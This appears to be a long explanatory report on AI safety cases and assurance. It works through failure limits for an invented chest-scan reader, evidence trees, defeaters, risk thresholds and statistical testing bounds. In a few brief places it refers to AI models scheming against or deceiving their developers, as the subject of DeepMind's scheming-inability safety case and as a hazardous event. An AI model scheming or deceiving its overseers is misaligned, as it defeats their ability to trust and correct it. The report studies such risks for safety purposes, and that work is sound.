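At release the total is 0.00089, just under the limit. Then the hospital buys more of the new scanners, which raises their share to 10% and the total to 0.00165. The claim fails although the model has not changed. At 2,000 scans a day, the budget now allows for 3.3 misses a day instead of 1.8.

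The developer can work out in advance when this will happen. If scans from the new scanners replace routine scans and the other figures stay the same, the total reaches 0.001 when their share is about 3.2%, or 63 scans a day. A re-evaluation trigger at 60 scans a day would give a little warning, and the hospital could check it by counting scans, without waiting for specialists to find misses.

Even at release, the failure limit for a patient on a new scanner is 1 in 100, ten times the overall limit. The large number of routine scans offsets this in the total but doesn't reduce the risk allowed for that patient. A regulator could limit that risk by capping each category as well as the sum.

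Levy and Perl illustrate the formula with a car's emergency braking system, for which they report no test results. They give sensor noise a weight of 1 because it is always present, then add weights for glare and scratched lenses, so the weights total more than 1 and can't be shares of use. They also set δ at one failure in a billion operating hours, while their test measures failures per altered image. If the camera took ten images a second and every misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be 36,000 times smaller. The scan example avoids both problems because each scan belongs to exactly one category and every figure is per scan.

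### When the claim expires

The claim is valid only while the new scanner's share stays within the cap. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a governance document should state which events end its validity, when it must be renewed even if none of those events occurs, and who is responsible for starting the renewal. For the scan reader, the entry might read: "Valid for version 2.3 on adult chest scans while the new scanner type accounts for no more than 60 scans a day. Expires after 12 months. The developer's head of safety starts the review."

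The paper's model is DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools under which a change is presumed to end a tool's approval unless the applicant shows that it is still valid. The paper contends that AI governance documents implicitly remain valid forever. That is a little overstated for the EU code of practice, which requires developers to state the conditions that would undermine a Model Report. But the code does not presume that a report has lapsed, and an aviation-style default would put more pressure on developers to check whether their reports still hold.

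If every small change cancelled the whole dossier, though, developers would avoid making useful repairs. Srivastava proposes a register in which each piece of evidence has a review date, a list of the components it depends on and a rating of how much it depends on each. The response then varies with the size of the change:

- If the evidence depends critically on a component, a patch calls for a review, a minor change for a new test, and a major change makes the evidence invalid.
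- If the component is relevant but not critical, a patch has no effect, a minor change calls for a review and a major one for a new test.
- If the component is peripheral, only a major change matters, and it calls for a review.

Retraining the scan reader would therefore invalidate the specialists' checks of the old version, but a study of how quickly doctors open flagged scans might need only a review. If the developer lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a new test, so the developer gains nothing by leaving the list blank. Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme does not add up small changes. Fifty patches that each look harmless could together produce a different system, which is a good reason to set a fixed expiry date as well.

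General-purpose models need especially clear expiry conditions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that a safety case may rely on a model lacking abilities that its developers are working to add. A jump in capability should therefore trigger a reassessment, even if the developer has not changed how people use the model.

### Who should set the limit

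Levy and Perl want public authorities to set δ after organized public deliberation, and standards bodies such as ISO and IEEE to turn the agreed values into technical standards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) also consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is too much. Aviation provides a precedent, since the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

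The EU code leaves this decision to the developers of the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the requirement to define the criteria in advance a safeguard because it stops developers from relaxing them just before a release. Developers may revise their criteria later, as long as they record what changed and why. The code also requires them to describe whether and how governments and other outsiders influence their release decisions.

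Developers do not necessarily ask anyone else what risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for how it had defined its risk tolerance, because there was no evidence that the company had consulted the public or regulators.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society, collected in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together. They worried that conflicts of interest could lead a company to underestimate its risks, deliberately or not, and so stay below a limit. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. The survey did not ask directly whether thresholds are appropriate, so it is weak evidence that experts want them at all.

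For a product like the scan reader, an authority should probably set the limit and the developer should propose the domain. The developer knows which images its tool can handle, and the hospital knows how many scans are urgent, but both may save money if the limit allows more misses. Levy and Perl likewise expect regulators and developers to define the domain together. The drawback is delay, because by their account no major jurisdiction has started setting such limits. Until one does, a limit that the developer publishes before testing is much better than none.

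### Why general-purpose models have no agreed number

Agreeing on thresholds for severe AI risks was a stated goal of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) attributes the difficulty of setting thresholds to a lack of historical data, the possibility of entirely new kinds of failure and the complex interactions between AI and society. The Forum is an industry body whose members have an interest in avoiding strict limits, but the difficulties are real. A general-purpose model also has no stable list of uses, so a developer could not confidently fill in the weights in Levy and Perl's formula.

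Proposed risk limits differ by as much as a factor of a million. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of government guidance and company policy by the think tank IAPS, surveys proposed limits for events that kill at least 1,000 people. The maximum tolerable probability ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. The sample limit of 1 in 10 million from Buhl and colleagues falls in the middle.

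Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These specify capabilities that, if a model has them, oblige the company to add safeguards or hold back a release. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define how much risk is too much, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because risk is harder to estimate reliably. Companies often skip the first step. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds often leave out external factors that affect the risk, such as who might misuse the model.

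The resulting thresholds are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examines three companies' policies on cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

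Anterola and colleagues propose translating such thresholds into expected harm per year, calculated by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. With invented figures of 10,000 attempts, a 1% success rate and $1 million in damage per successful attack, the expected harm is $100 million. If AI doubles the success rate, expected harm rises by another $100 million. The researchers then adjust the result for how openly the developer releases the model.

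Reliable inputs are much harder to find than the formula. The estimate used for global cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the success rates and numbers of attacks are assumptions chosen for illustration. For biological weapons, the evidence was judged too thin to support a number.

Many developers also argue from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. A moving baseline can hide a large increase. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, every release may look acceptable, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was. A developer that relies on such a comparison should fix the baseline to a named model or date.

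## How the dossier is built: claims, arguments and evidence entries

The claim "at most 1 miss in 1,000 scans" is too large to check in one go, so the developer splits it into smaller claims until a particular test, proof or record can support each one. Safety engineers call this structure claims, arguments and evidence. Lee and colleagues define evidence as an artefact, such as a test result, and an argument as the rule that connects it to a claim.

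### A small tree for the scan reader

For the invented scan reader, the tree might look like this:

- Claim 1: Version 2.3 misses an urgent finding on at most 1 in 1,000 adult chest scans.
  - Claim 1.1: The tool stayed below that limit on the scans that specialists checked. Evidence: 60 days of random checks. Assumption: the specialists answered before they saw the tool's output. Defeater: a specialist may overlook the same finding as the tool.
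  - Claim 1.2: The scans the tool will read next resemble the ones the specialists checked. Evidence: daily counts by scanner and patient age. Assumption: those two features capture the differences that matter. Defeater: the hospital is buying more of the new scanners.
  - Claim 1.3: The hospital runs the version that the specialists checked. Evidence: a digital fingerprint of the installed file. Assumption: the software inside the scanners has not changed. Defeater: the scanner's manufacturer can update that software without telling the developer.

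A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. The step from the three smaller claims to the top one has a defeater because the hospital samples only scans that the tool has read, which leaves out any it failed to read. Suppose the software crashes for 12 hours and 1,000 scans go through unread, 20 of them urgent. In a 60-day period with 120,000 scans, those 20 misses add about 0.00017 to the failure probability, a sixth of the limit. None of the three claims covers this, so the tree needs a Claim 1.4 about outages.

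Each claim also depends on a different kind of reasoning. Claim 1.1 is statistical, so more checks strengthen it. Claim 1.2 generalizes from past scans to future ones, and no number of past checks can guarantee it. Claim 1.3 is close to a deduction, which holds as long as its premises do. Lee and colleagues recommend stating which kind of reasoning supports each claim. That would help the developer of the scan reader avoid paying for another 10,000 checks when the weakness is in Claim 1.2.

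This tree covers only the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides a whole-system case into four arguments, which cover ethical trade-offs, the wider system and its hazards, any model trained for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model inside the system. These arguments have to be linked. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The clinical claim that it will not needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high depends on the technical claim that training penalized such recommendations.

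### One complete evidence entry

The entry behind Claim 1.1 could read as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Supports | Claim 1.1 |
| System | Scan reader version 2.3, with the fingerprint of the installed file |
| Measure | Scans where a specialist reported an urgent finding and the tool raised no flag, divided by all scans checked |
| Result | 1 miss in 6,000 checks; upper bound of 0.00079 at 95% confidence |
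| Period and conditions | 1 March to 29 April 2026; adult chest scans; no more than 60 scans a day from the new scanner type |
| Source data | Scan numbers, the tool's answers, the specialists' answers and the program that picked the sample |
| Assumptions | Random selection; specialists answered first; the developer fixed the number of checks in advance |
| Open defeaters | D-3: the tool and the specialist may overlook the same finding |
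| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the model changes or the new scanners exceed their cap |
| Responsible | The person who ran the analysis and the person who checked it, with dates |

The result passes because 0.00079 is below the limit of 0.001, but D-3 could overturn it. If 2% of scans are urgent, the specialists would have found about 120 urgent cases among the 6,000. Suppose they overlooked six more, roughly 1 in 20, and the tool missed the same six. The tool would then have missed 7 in 6,000, or 0.0012, which is above the limit even without a margin for chance.

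Having a second specialist re-read 500 of the scans with no reported finding would not settle the doubt, because the specialist would find an average of only 0.5 missed cases. The hospital might learn more by looking up which patients received an urgent diagnosis in the weeks after their scans. Until it does, the dossier should record the claim as passed and D-3 as open.

### Recording unresolved doubts

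Most safety cases have no good place for an entry like D-3. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often too vaguely to use. Several in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." Their proposal is a standard card for each defeater. It opens with an identifier, a type, a version, a date and a status, which can be open, mitigated or residual. Six questions follow:

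- What claim or evidence does the defeater affect, and how did somebody discover it?
- Why does it matter, and what does that judgment assume?
- Who raised it, and with what expertise or software?
- When does it arise, and how often?
- Where in the system, and under what conditions?
- How will the team monitor or reduce it, and what risk will be left?

One completed card concerns a drone that has to detect and avoid other aircraft. It combines radio signals, radar and a camera, which is intended to be safer than relying on one sensor. When the sensors disagree, the drone can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore", as it did in 15 of 100 test missions. The team's remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which not every drone model can do. The card also lists radar clutter as a cause, which this remedy does not address. The card's status is still "open",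 and a reviewer can see why from the card alone.

The evidence for the cards is thin because the research team filled them in for both case studies and has not yet tested whether other engineers or auditors find them useful. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer lists many trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones. Outside reviewers can help by raising doubts the developer omitted. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports substantive new concerns that materially affected the scope of a case its developer had already published.

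A dossier also needs a rule for how an open defeater affects a claim, and the cards do not include one. For the scan reader, the developer could agree with the hospital that the claim is provisional while any open defeater could push the failure probability over the limit, and set a date for resolving that defeater.

### Entries that software can combine

A hospital tool with four claims can live in a document. A company that releases a new version every week would struggle to keep hundreds of entries current by hand. Zhao therefore proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, in which software reads the entries, works out what a change affects and decides whether a release may go ahead. Its basic unit is the Formal Safety Assertion, a record with six fields. Zhao's example describes an image classifier:

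- PropertyID, a machine-readable name for the property: "Robustness.Adv.L2", meaning resistance to images that an attacker has slightly altered.
- Description, the same property in words.
- Metric, the exact measurement: accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with alterations up to size 0.5.
- Value, the result: 0.85.
- Evidence, a fingerprint of the model file and a link to the test log.
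- Context, the conditions: the type of model, the set of images and the software version.

These six fields overlap with about half of the scan reader's entry. None is reserved for assumptions, defeaters, an expiry date or the uncertainty of the result, although Zhao suggests that the value could later include a confidence interval. The six fields are not enough even for the paper's own case study, which stores document counts under a separate label, "metadata".

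Three kinds of rule then derive new assertions from old ones. Propagation rules say what happens to an assertion when somebody changes the thing it describes. In the case study, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. The developer adds 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 0.80. The rule takes the weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

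That is a fair summary of the collection, but it is less informative about the answers. If half of the users' questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the material they rely on is 0.875.

A propagation rule can also replace one property with another. The assertion that a training set contains no personal information is either true or false. For a model trained on that set, Zhao's rule replaces this assertion with a score between 0 and 1 for how well the model resists attempts to find out what was in its training data. That score can't be calculated from the original assertion, so the developer has to run a new test.

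Aggregation rules combine assertions about components that work side by side. Zhao's example is a pair of models that vote, one with a robustness of 0.8 and the other with 0.6. The suggested rule takes the lower value, 0.6, and calls this conservative. Whether it is depends on how the system uses the two answers and on how often the models fail on the same inputs:

| How the system combines two models | Lowest possible value | If failures are independent | Highest possible value |
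|---|---|---|---|
| Both must be right | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| They vote, and a coin toss settles ties | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One right answer is enough | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The first row describes a system in which, say, one model locates the lungs and another assesses them. The first model fails on 20% of inputs and the second on 40%. If they never fail on the same input, the system fails on 60% and its robustness is 0.4. The "conservative" 0.6 is the best possible case, and requires every failure of the better model to coincide with a failure of the worse one. For the other two arrangements, 0.6 is cautious. An aggregation rule should therefore specify how the system combines the models' answers and what is assumed about shared failures. Zhao allows other functions, such as a weighted average, but the assertion has no field to record why the developer chose one.

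Dependency rules make one assertion conditional on others. The chatbot counts as "truthful" only if its documents are accurate and its search component finds the right ones. A performance score counts only if the training run finished properly, which the case study defines as an error measure below 0.05 for the last ten passes through the data. This stops a developer from relying on a good score from a broken training run. The conditions for truthfulness are incomplete because they cover only what the chatbot reads, and a language model can misreport an accurate document. The formula makes these conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a developer who treats them as a definition could certify a chatbot that isn't truthful.

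The assertions form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links that never loops back on itself. If a developer changes a set of documents, the software follows the links forward and rechecks only what depends on those documents. Before each release, an automatic gate checks the graph against a written policy and returns "go" or "no go". The policy might require, for example, that the chatbot be truthful and resist more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards. For qualities that nobody can measure well, Zhao suggests that the policy could also require an expert's signed approval.

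The prototype shows that the rules fit together in one worked example with illustrative numbers. Zhao calls it a proof of concept and does not claim that it applies universally. Zhao argues from the number of calculations that a full check would take seconds, but gives no measured times. Zhao also does not compare the gate's decisions with those of human reviewers or count how many unsafe releases the gate would catch. The one violation in the case study, a rise in the chatbot's factual errors, happens after release, so it does not test the gate.

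### One confidence number for the whole argument

Software that can combine entries can also calculate a single figure, such as 93% confidence that the system is safe. Some methods multiply probabilities up the tree. Others use subjective logic, which divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

Confidence in separate claims is hard to combine into one figure. Suppose the scan reader's developer is 95% sure of each of its four claims. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95 to the power of 4, or 81%. If the developer then makes the argument more careful by splitting each claim in two, and is 95% sure of each half, the figure drops to 66%, although nobody has learned anything bad about the tool. Averaging can hide a serious doubt, since nine trivial claims at 99% and one crucial claim at 10% average 90%.

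Graydon and Holloway examined the published methods for measuring confidence in 2017 and found that they can give implausible results. Supporters had mostly defended their methods with examples in which the answer looked reasonable, and seldom with experiments or historical data. Gohar and colleagues cite the same investigation to warn that people can also manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigor.

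A more defensible calculation adds the chances of error. If each of four claims has at most a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, whether or not the claims are independent. But somebody still has to justify the 5%, which for Claim 1.2 would be an opinion. The 95% confidence level in the entry for Claim 1.1 doesn't justify it either, because that level is not the probability that this particular claim is true. An assessor will usually learn more from the four claims and their open defeaters than from a score that merges them.

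### Carrying the argument through an update

In a January 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues offer the continuous-evolution pattern, a reusable outline for systems that keep changing. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. Three arguments support this claim: the developer followed a formal procedure for making and reversing changes, the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and the indicators the developer tracks in operation stay within limits set in advance. Every piece of evidence needs a date and a link to earlier versions, and the record must show who approved the revised case.

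The outline's test for the second argument, "no statistically significant degradation", should be stricter because a developer can pass it by testing too little. Suppose the scan reader's old version misses 1 scan in 1,000 and the new version misses 3. If specialists check 1,000 scans with each version, they will typically find about one miss with the old version and three with the new, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The update would pass even though it had tripled the failure probability. The developer should have to show that any increase in that probability is smaller than a stated margin. Lee and colleagues use such a margin in another of their outlines, for systems that replace human judgment where no correct answer exists.

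They tested that other outline, not the continuous-evolution pattern, on a government pilot in which the language model GPT-4o replaced one of two people who score bids for public contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the AI and a human reviewer were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases, compared with 3.0% for two humans. The tree makes the weak points easy to find. The difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to less than one bid. The paper also introduces the 5% margin as a limit on the difference between the two processes, but then compares it with the 2.8% itself. Finally, consistency is indirect evidence of fairness or safety, because two reviewers can agree on the wrong supplier.

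The same paper sketches three tools. Developers would use a Builder, which starts from their risk assessment, lists the claims and the evidence each one needs, and updates the case after every round of design or testing. A government body or accredited outsider would use a Validator to check whether the case is complete, consistent and in line with standards such as ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A Registry would store the approved versions so that oversight bodies could trace changes and compare systems. It could be especially useful for handling defeaters. If one hospital discovered that a scanner update had disrupted its tool, the regulator could look up every other product whose case depends on the scanner software staying the same. So far the three tools are only a proposal, and even if a Validator found every field filled in, the argument could still be unsound.

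### A safety case or a risk report

The same evidence can support both a safety case and a risk report. A safety case for the scan reader would be an argument that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. A risk report would describe how much risk remains: the checks suggest about one missed finding every three days, but the true rate could be as high as 1.6 a day, or higher still if specialists overlook the same findings as the scan reader.

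In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues for the second kind for catastrophic risk from the most capable models. Greenblatt argues that a researcher whose job is to show that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is, and that the company will want the case to make it look good. The pressure is worse if the company would release the model anyway. In an earlier essay, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce a demanding case, which might have to show a total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

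Greenblatt's risk report would instead collect the best evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and questions the company cannot answer. It would not need to state an overall level of risk, since experts disagree so much about how to interpret the evidence. Independent outsiders would review both the report and anything the company removed before publication.

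The main objection, which Redwood Research published in the same essay, is that a risk report may shift the burden of proof away from the developer, where it belongs. Companies can avoid looking for bad news, so evidence will often be scarce. In a risk report, scarce evidence means that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue, whereas in a safety case it means that the company has failed to show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt accepts that developers should bear the burden, but expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that a bad case would lead anyone to take strong action. Greenblatt would still have companies say when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and suggests that they might include a safety case in the report for others to criticize.

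Safety engineers can reply that this describes safety cases done badly. Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on frontier AI departs from established methods, and they sketch an alternative that starts from hazardous events, such as a model deceiving its developers. Listing a case's defeaters also requires the writer to look for reasons against it, at least in principle. The reply would be stronger with better evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues support safety cases but concede that organizations adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they are useful. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, an essay from January 2026, reports disagreement among experts and considers comprehensive cases for frontier AI unlikely for at least four years.

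For the scan reader, a safety case is the better choice, because the hospital can measure the failure probability and refuse the tool if the bound is too high. It should still publish the expected number of misses, which takes no extra work. Greenblatt's worry is much more serious where nobody can measure the risk, as with catastrophic misuse. In those cases, the most honest option seems to be a report that includes both the attempted safety case and the objections to it. The EU code's Model Report already does part of this by combining a justification with evaluation results.

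Anthropic has moved to risk reports, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits it to publishing every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and some internal ones. In it, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat, explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and describe noteworthy cases in which it departed from the safeguards in its last report. A significantly more capable public model requires a separate analysis between reports.

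The policy still says that developers should make a "strong argument" for safety at each level of capability, but mostly as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this if its competitors do not. It would require itself to make such an argument if, for example, it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a lower "tracked" capability level needs an assessment of the remaining risk. If it reaches a "critical" level, Google must also write a safety case, and an internal body must find the risk acceptable before external release. Google may update both documents after release, for instance because of an incident, and it sends any material change to the safety case back to that body. Google DeepMind has also published a safety case arguing that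 its models lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming against their developers.

Neither form specifies who judges the argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and also decides what counts as one. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, with approval from the board and an oversight trust when the case depends heavily on comparisons with competitors. The policy requires a full outside review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information.

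## Proving a failure limit before release: samples and formal proofs

Before release, a developer can support a failure limit by testing a random sample of inputs and calculating how high the failure probability could still be. It can also prove mathematically that a particular failure never happens under stated conditions. Sampling works well for a limit like the invented scan reader's 1 in 1,000 but becomes impractical for limits near 1 in a billion. Proofs have so far worked only for small systems or narrow properties.

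### How many tests a limit requires

Suppose the scan reader's true failure probability is exactly the limit, δ. Each randomly chosen scan then passes with probability 1 − δ, and n scans in a row pass with probability (1 − δ)^n. If that number is very small, a developer who sees n passes in a row has good reason to think that the true failure probability is below the limit. For 95% confidence, "very small" means at most α = 0.05, so the developer needs

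(1 − δ)^n ≤ α, or n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − δ)

This gives the 2,995 scans required for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The specialists would need 30 days to check them. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the limit gives roughly the number of scans needed.

This test can reject good tools because a single miss fails it. A tool that misses 1 scan in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would still fail about one time in four. The developer can allow one miss by testing about 4,700 scans, or two by testing about 6,300. With two misses allowed, the same tool would pass about 97% of the time. But the developer has to choose the number of scans beforehand. If it starts with 2,995 and moves on to the larger tests whenever the tool fails, its chance of approving a tool that is exactly at the limit rises from 5% to about 9%.

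The hospital also has to collect the sample before the tool is in use. It could run the tool in the background for a month while doctors work as before. It could also use archived scans, since the patients' later diagnoses would reveal findings that a specialist overlooked. The developer would then have to show that none of those scans were in the tool's training data.

A hospital that can pick urgent scans at random from its archive could test far fewer scans, because the tool can only miss a finding on an urgent scan. If 2% of scans are urgent, the limit allows 1 miss per 20 urgent scans, and 59 urgent scans without a miss are enough to support it. The 2,995 random scans contain about 60 urgent ones, so the specialists read the other 2,935 mainly to find those. Testing 59 urgent scans from the archive gives the same assurance, as long as the urgent share stays at 2% or less. However, it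 provides little evidence about any particular illness. If 1 urgent scan in 60 shows a torn aorta, the whole test probably includes one such patient.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If each patient has three scans and the tool tends to fail on all three or none, 2,995 scans provide little more evidence than 1,000 scans from different patients would.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more

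Levy and Perl use a different bound in their certification scheme. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average, for any quantity with a fixed minimum and maximum. For results between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the sample average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). The developer therefore needs

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²)

A margin of t = 0.001 at 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million scans, 500 times as many as before. The tool would still have to finish without a miss, because even one would push the upper bound over the limit.

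The number is so high because the inequality has to hold for every possible tool, including one that fails half the time. The results of such a tool vary the most. In 3,000 tests, its measured failure rate would typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points. For a tool that fails 1 time in 1,000, the typical error is only 0.06 points, but Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of the fact that failures are rare. The required number of tests therefore grows with the square of 1/δ, while failure-free testing grows only in proportion to 1/δ. At 95% confidence, the difference looks like this:

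| Failure limit | Tests without a failure | Time at 100 checks a day | Tests under Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years | 15 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 82,000 years | 1.5 × 10^18 |

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and might lead a developer to abandon a model that is safe enough. When each test either passes or fails, there is no good reason to take that risk, since the first formula is just as rigorous. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for averaging scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, as Levy and Perl's scheme does.

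### Estimating rare failures with RoMA and gRoMA

The scheme relies on two statistical tools. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced a method for estimating failures that are too rare to count. It measures how close a model comes to failing. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

1. Take one image and make, say, 1,000 copies with small random changes.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the highest confidence score it gives to any label other than the original one.
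3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to extreme values.
4. If they do not, rescale them with a power function (the Box–Cox transformation) and check again. If they still do not, stop without a result.
5. Count the standard deviations between the average score and the score at which a wrong answer counts as a failure, and read the failure probability off the normal curve.

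In one example, the average score was 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, and a wrong answer counted as a failure only if its score was above 0.6. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% of changed images should fail. Wrong answers with lower confidence do not count, on the reasoning that the system should warn its operator when it is unsure.

A failure rate of 4% would be easy to measure by counting failures directly. RoMA is more useful when failures are so rare that 1,000 copies contain none, because it can still estimate the rate from a normal curve. That estimate depends on the scores fitting the curve. Before rescaling, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores. After rescaling, RoMA produced a result for 82% to 90% of the images, depending on the experiment. The published averages leave out the remaining images,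 which may be more or less fragile than those included.

gRoMA extends the method from one image to a whole category. It draws a sample of images from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the model classifies correctly, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, tried this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, with 100 images per category. The average robustness, meaning the share of changed copies that do not fail, ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. Each category took less than 21 minutes. The airplane score is flattering, since those images all showed one type of airliner.

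The error margin in that experiment was five percentage points, so a robustness of 99.52% implies a failure probability of about 0.5%, but it could be as high as 5.5%. Levy and colleagues report a chance below 0.16% that an average over 100 images overstates the true robustness by more than this margin. They calculated this with Hoeffding's inequality, assuming that robustness scores stay within five standard deviations of the mean, a range they estimated from the same images. A few very fragile images missing from the sample would break this assumption. Using the full range of possible scores, 0 to 1, the inequality allows a chance of up to 61%.

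gRoMA's score also measures something different from the hospital's claim. It skips images that the model gets wrong from the start, which were 6.3% of the test images for this network. Applied to the scan reader, it would estimate how often noise makes the tool drop a correct flag. It would not estimate how often the tool misses a finding on a clean scan. The developer could still use RoMA to look for fragile scans, and cheaply, since a slightly altered scan normally has the same correct answer and needs no new specialist. It would need the specialists' random sample as well.

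### How accurate the estimates are

Levy and Perl support RoMA by comparing it with exact counting. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) introduced the exact method, which calculates what share of possible inputs violates a safety requirement. It divides the range of inputs into smaller and smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe ones.

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) ran exact counting and RoMA on twelve test cases. Exact counting finished on six small artificial networks, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point on all of them, though exact counting was faster on two. On the other six, including five networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, exact counting hit a 24-hour limit while RoMA finished in under 16 minutes. RoMA therefore saved the most time on the networks where its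 accuracy is unknown.

In the six checkable cases, between 11% and 95% of the inputs violated the requirement, so none of them tested RoMA's estimates of rare failures. In one case, RoMA estimated the share at 9.64% when it was actually 10.60%, which makes the network look safer than it is. An error of about one percentage point may be acceptable there, but it would be ten times the scan reader's failure limit.

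The normality check is less reliable for language. The same researchers tested two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, on labeling sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the confidence scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they added typos, the scores failed the check even after rescaling.

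RoMA's estimates for typing errors were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with 94.61% and 93.84% from testing every possible single-letter error. This is encouraging for random sampling but only weak support for the normal curve, because failures in about 1 of every 17 altered sentences are common enough to count directly. These models also choose between two labels, whereas a chatbot that writes free text has no second-choice label whose score RoMA could use.

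### A limit of one in a billion

Levy and Perl's example of a car's emergency brake has a failure limit of one in a billion (10^-9). They correctly write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many tests it needs to certify this limit at 99% confidence, but they do not give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10^18. A simulator that tested a million images a second would take 73,000 years to run that many tests. If no test failed, 4.6 billion images would be enough, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed.

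Using the normal curve does not solve this problem for RoMA. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 scores is typically only a little more than three above it. Passing the normality check is almost no evidence about the part of the curve where the developer has no data. Even if the scores do follow a normal curve, a true standard deviation 5% larger than the estimate makes the failure probability more than five times as high. RoMA has been shown to be accurate to one percentage point, which is ten million times the one-in-a-billion limit.

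The brake's limit is also per operating hour. At ten images a second, with every misread image counted as a failure, it becomes about 2.8 × 10^-14 failures per image. Demonstrating this by testing would take about 1.7 × 10^14 images without a failure, or 4.6 billion hours of driving. Successive images are not independent either, since glare that blinds the camera in one will probably blind it in the next.

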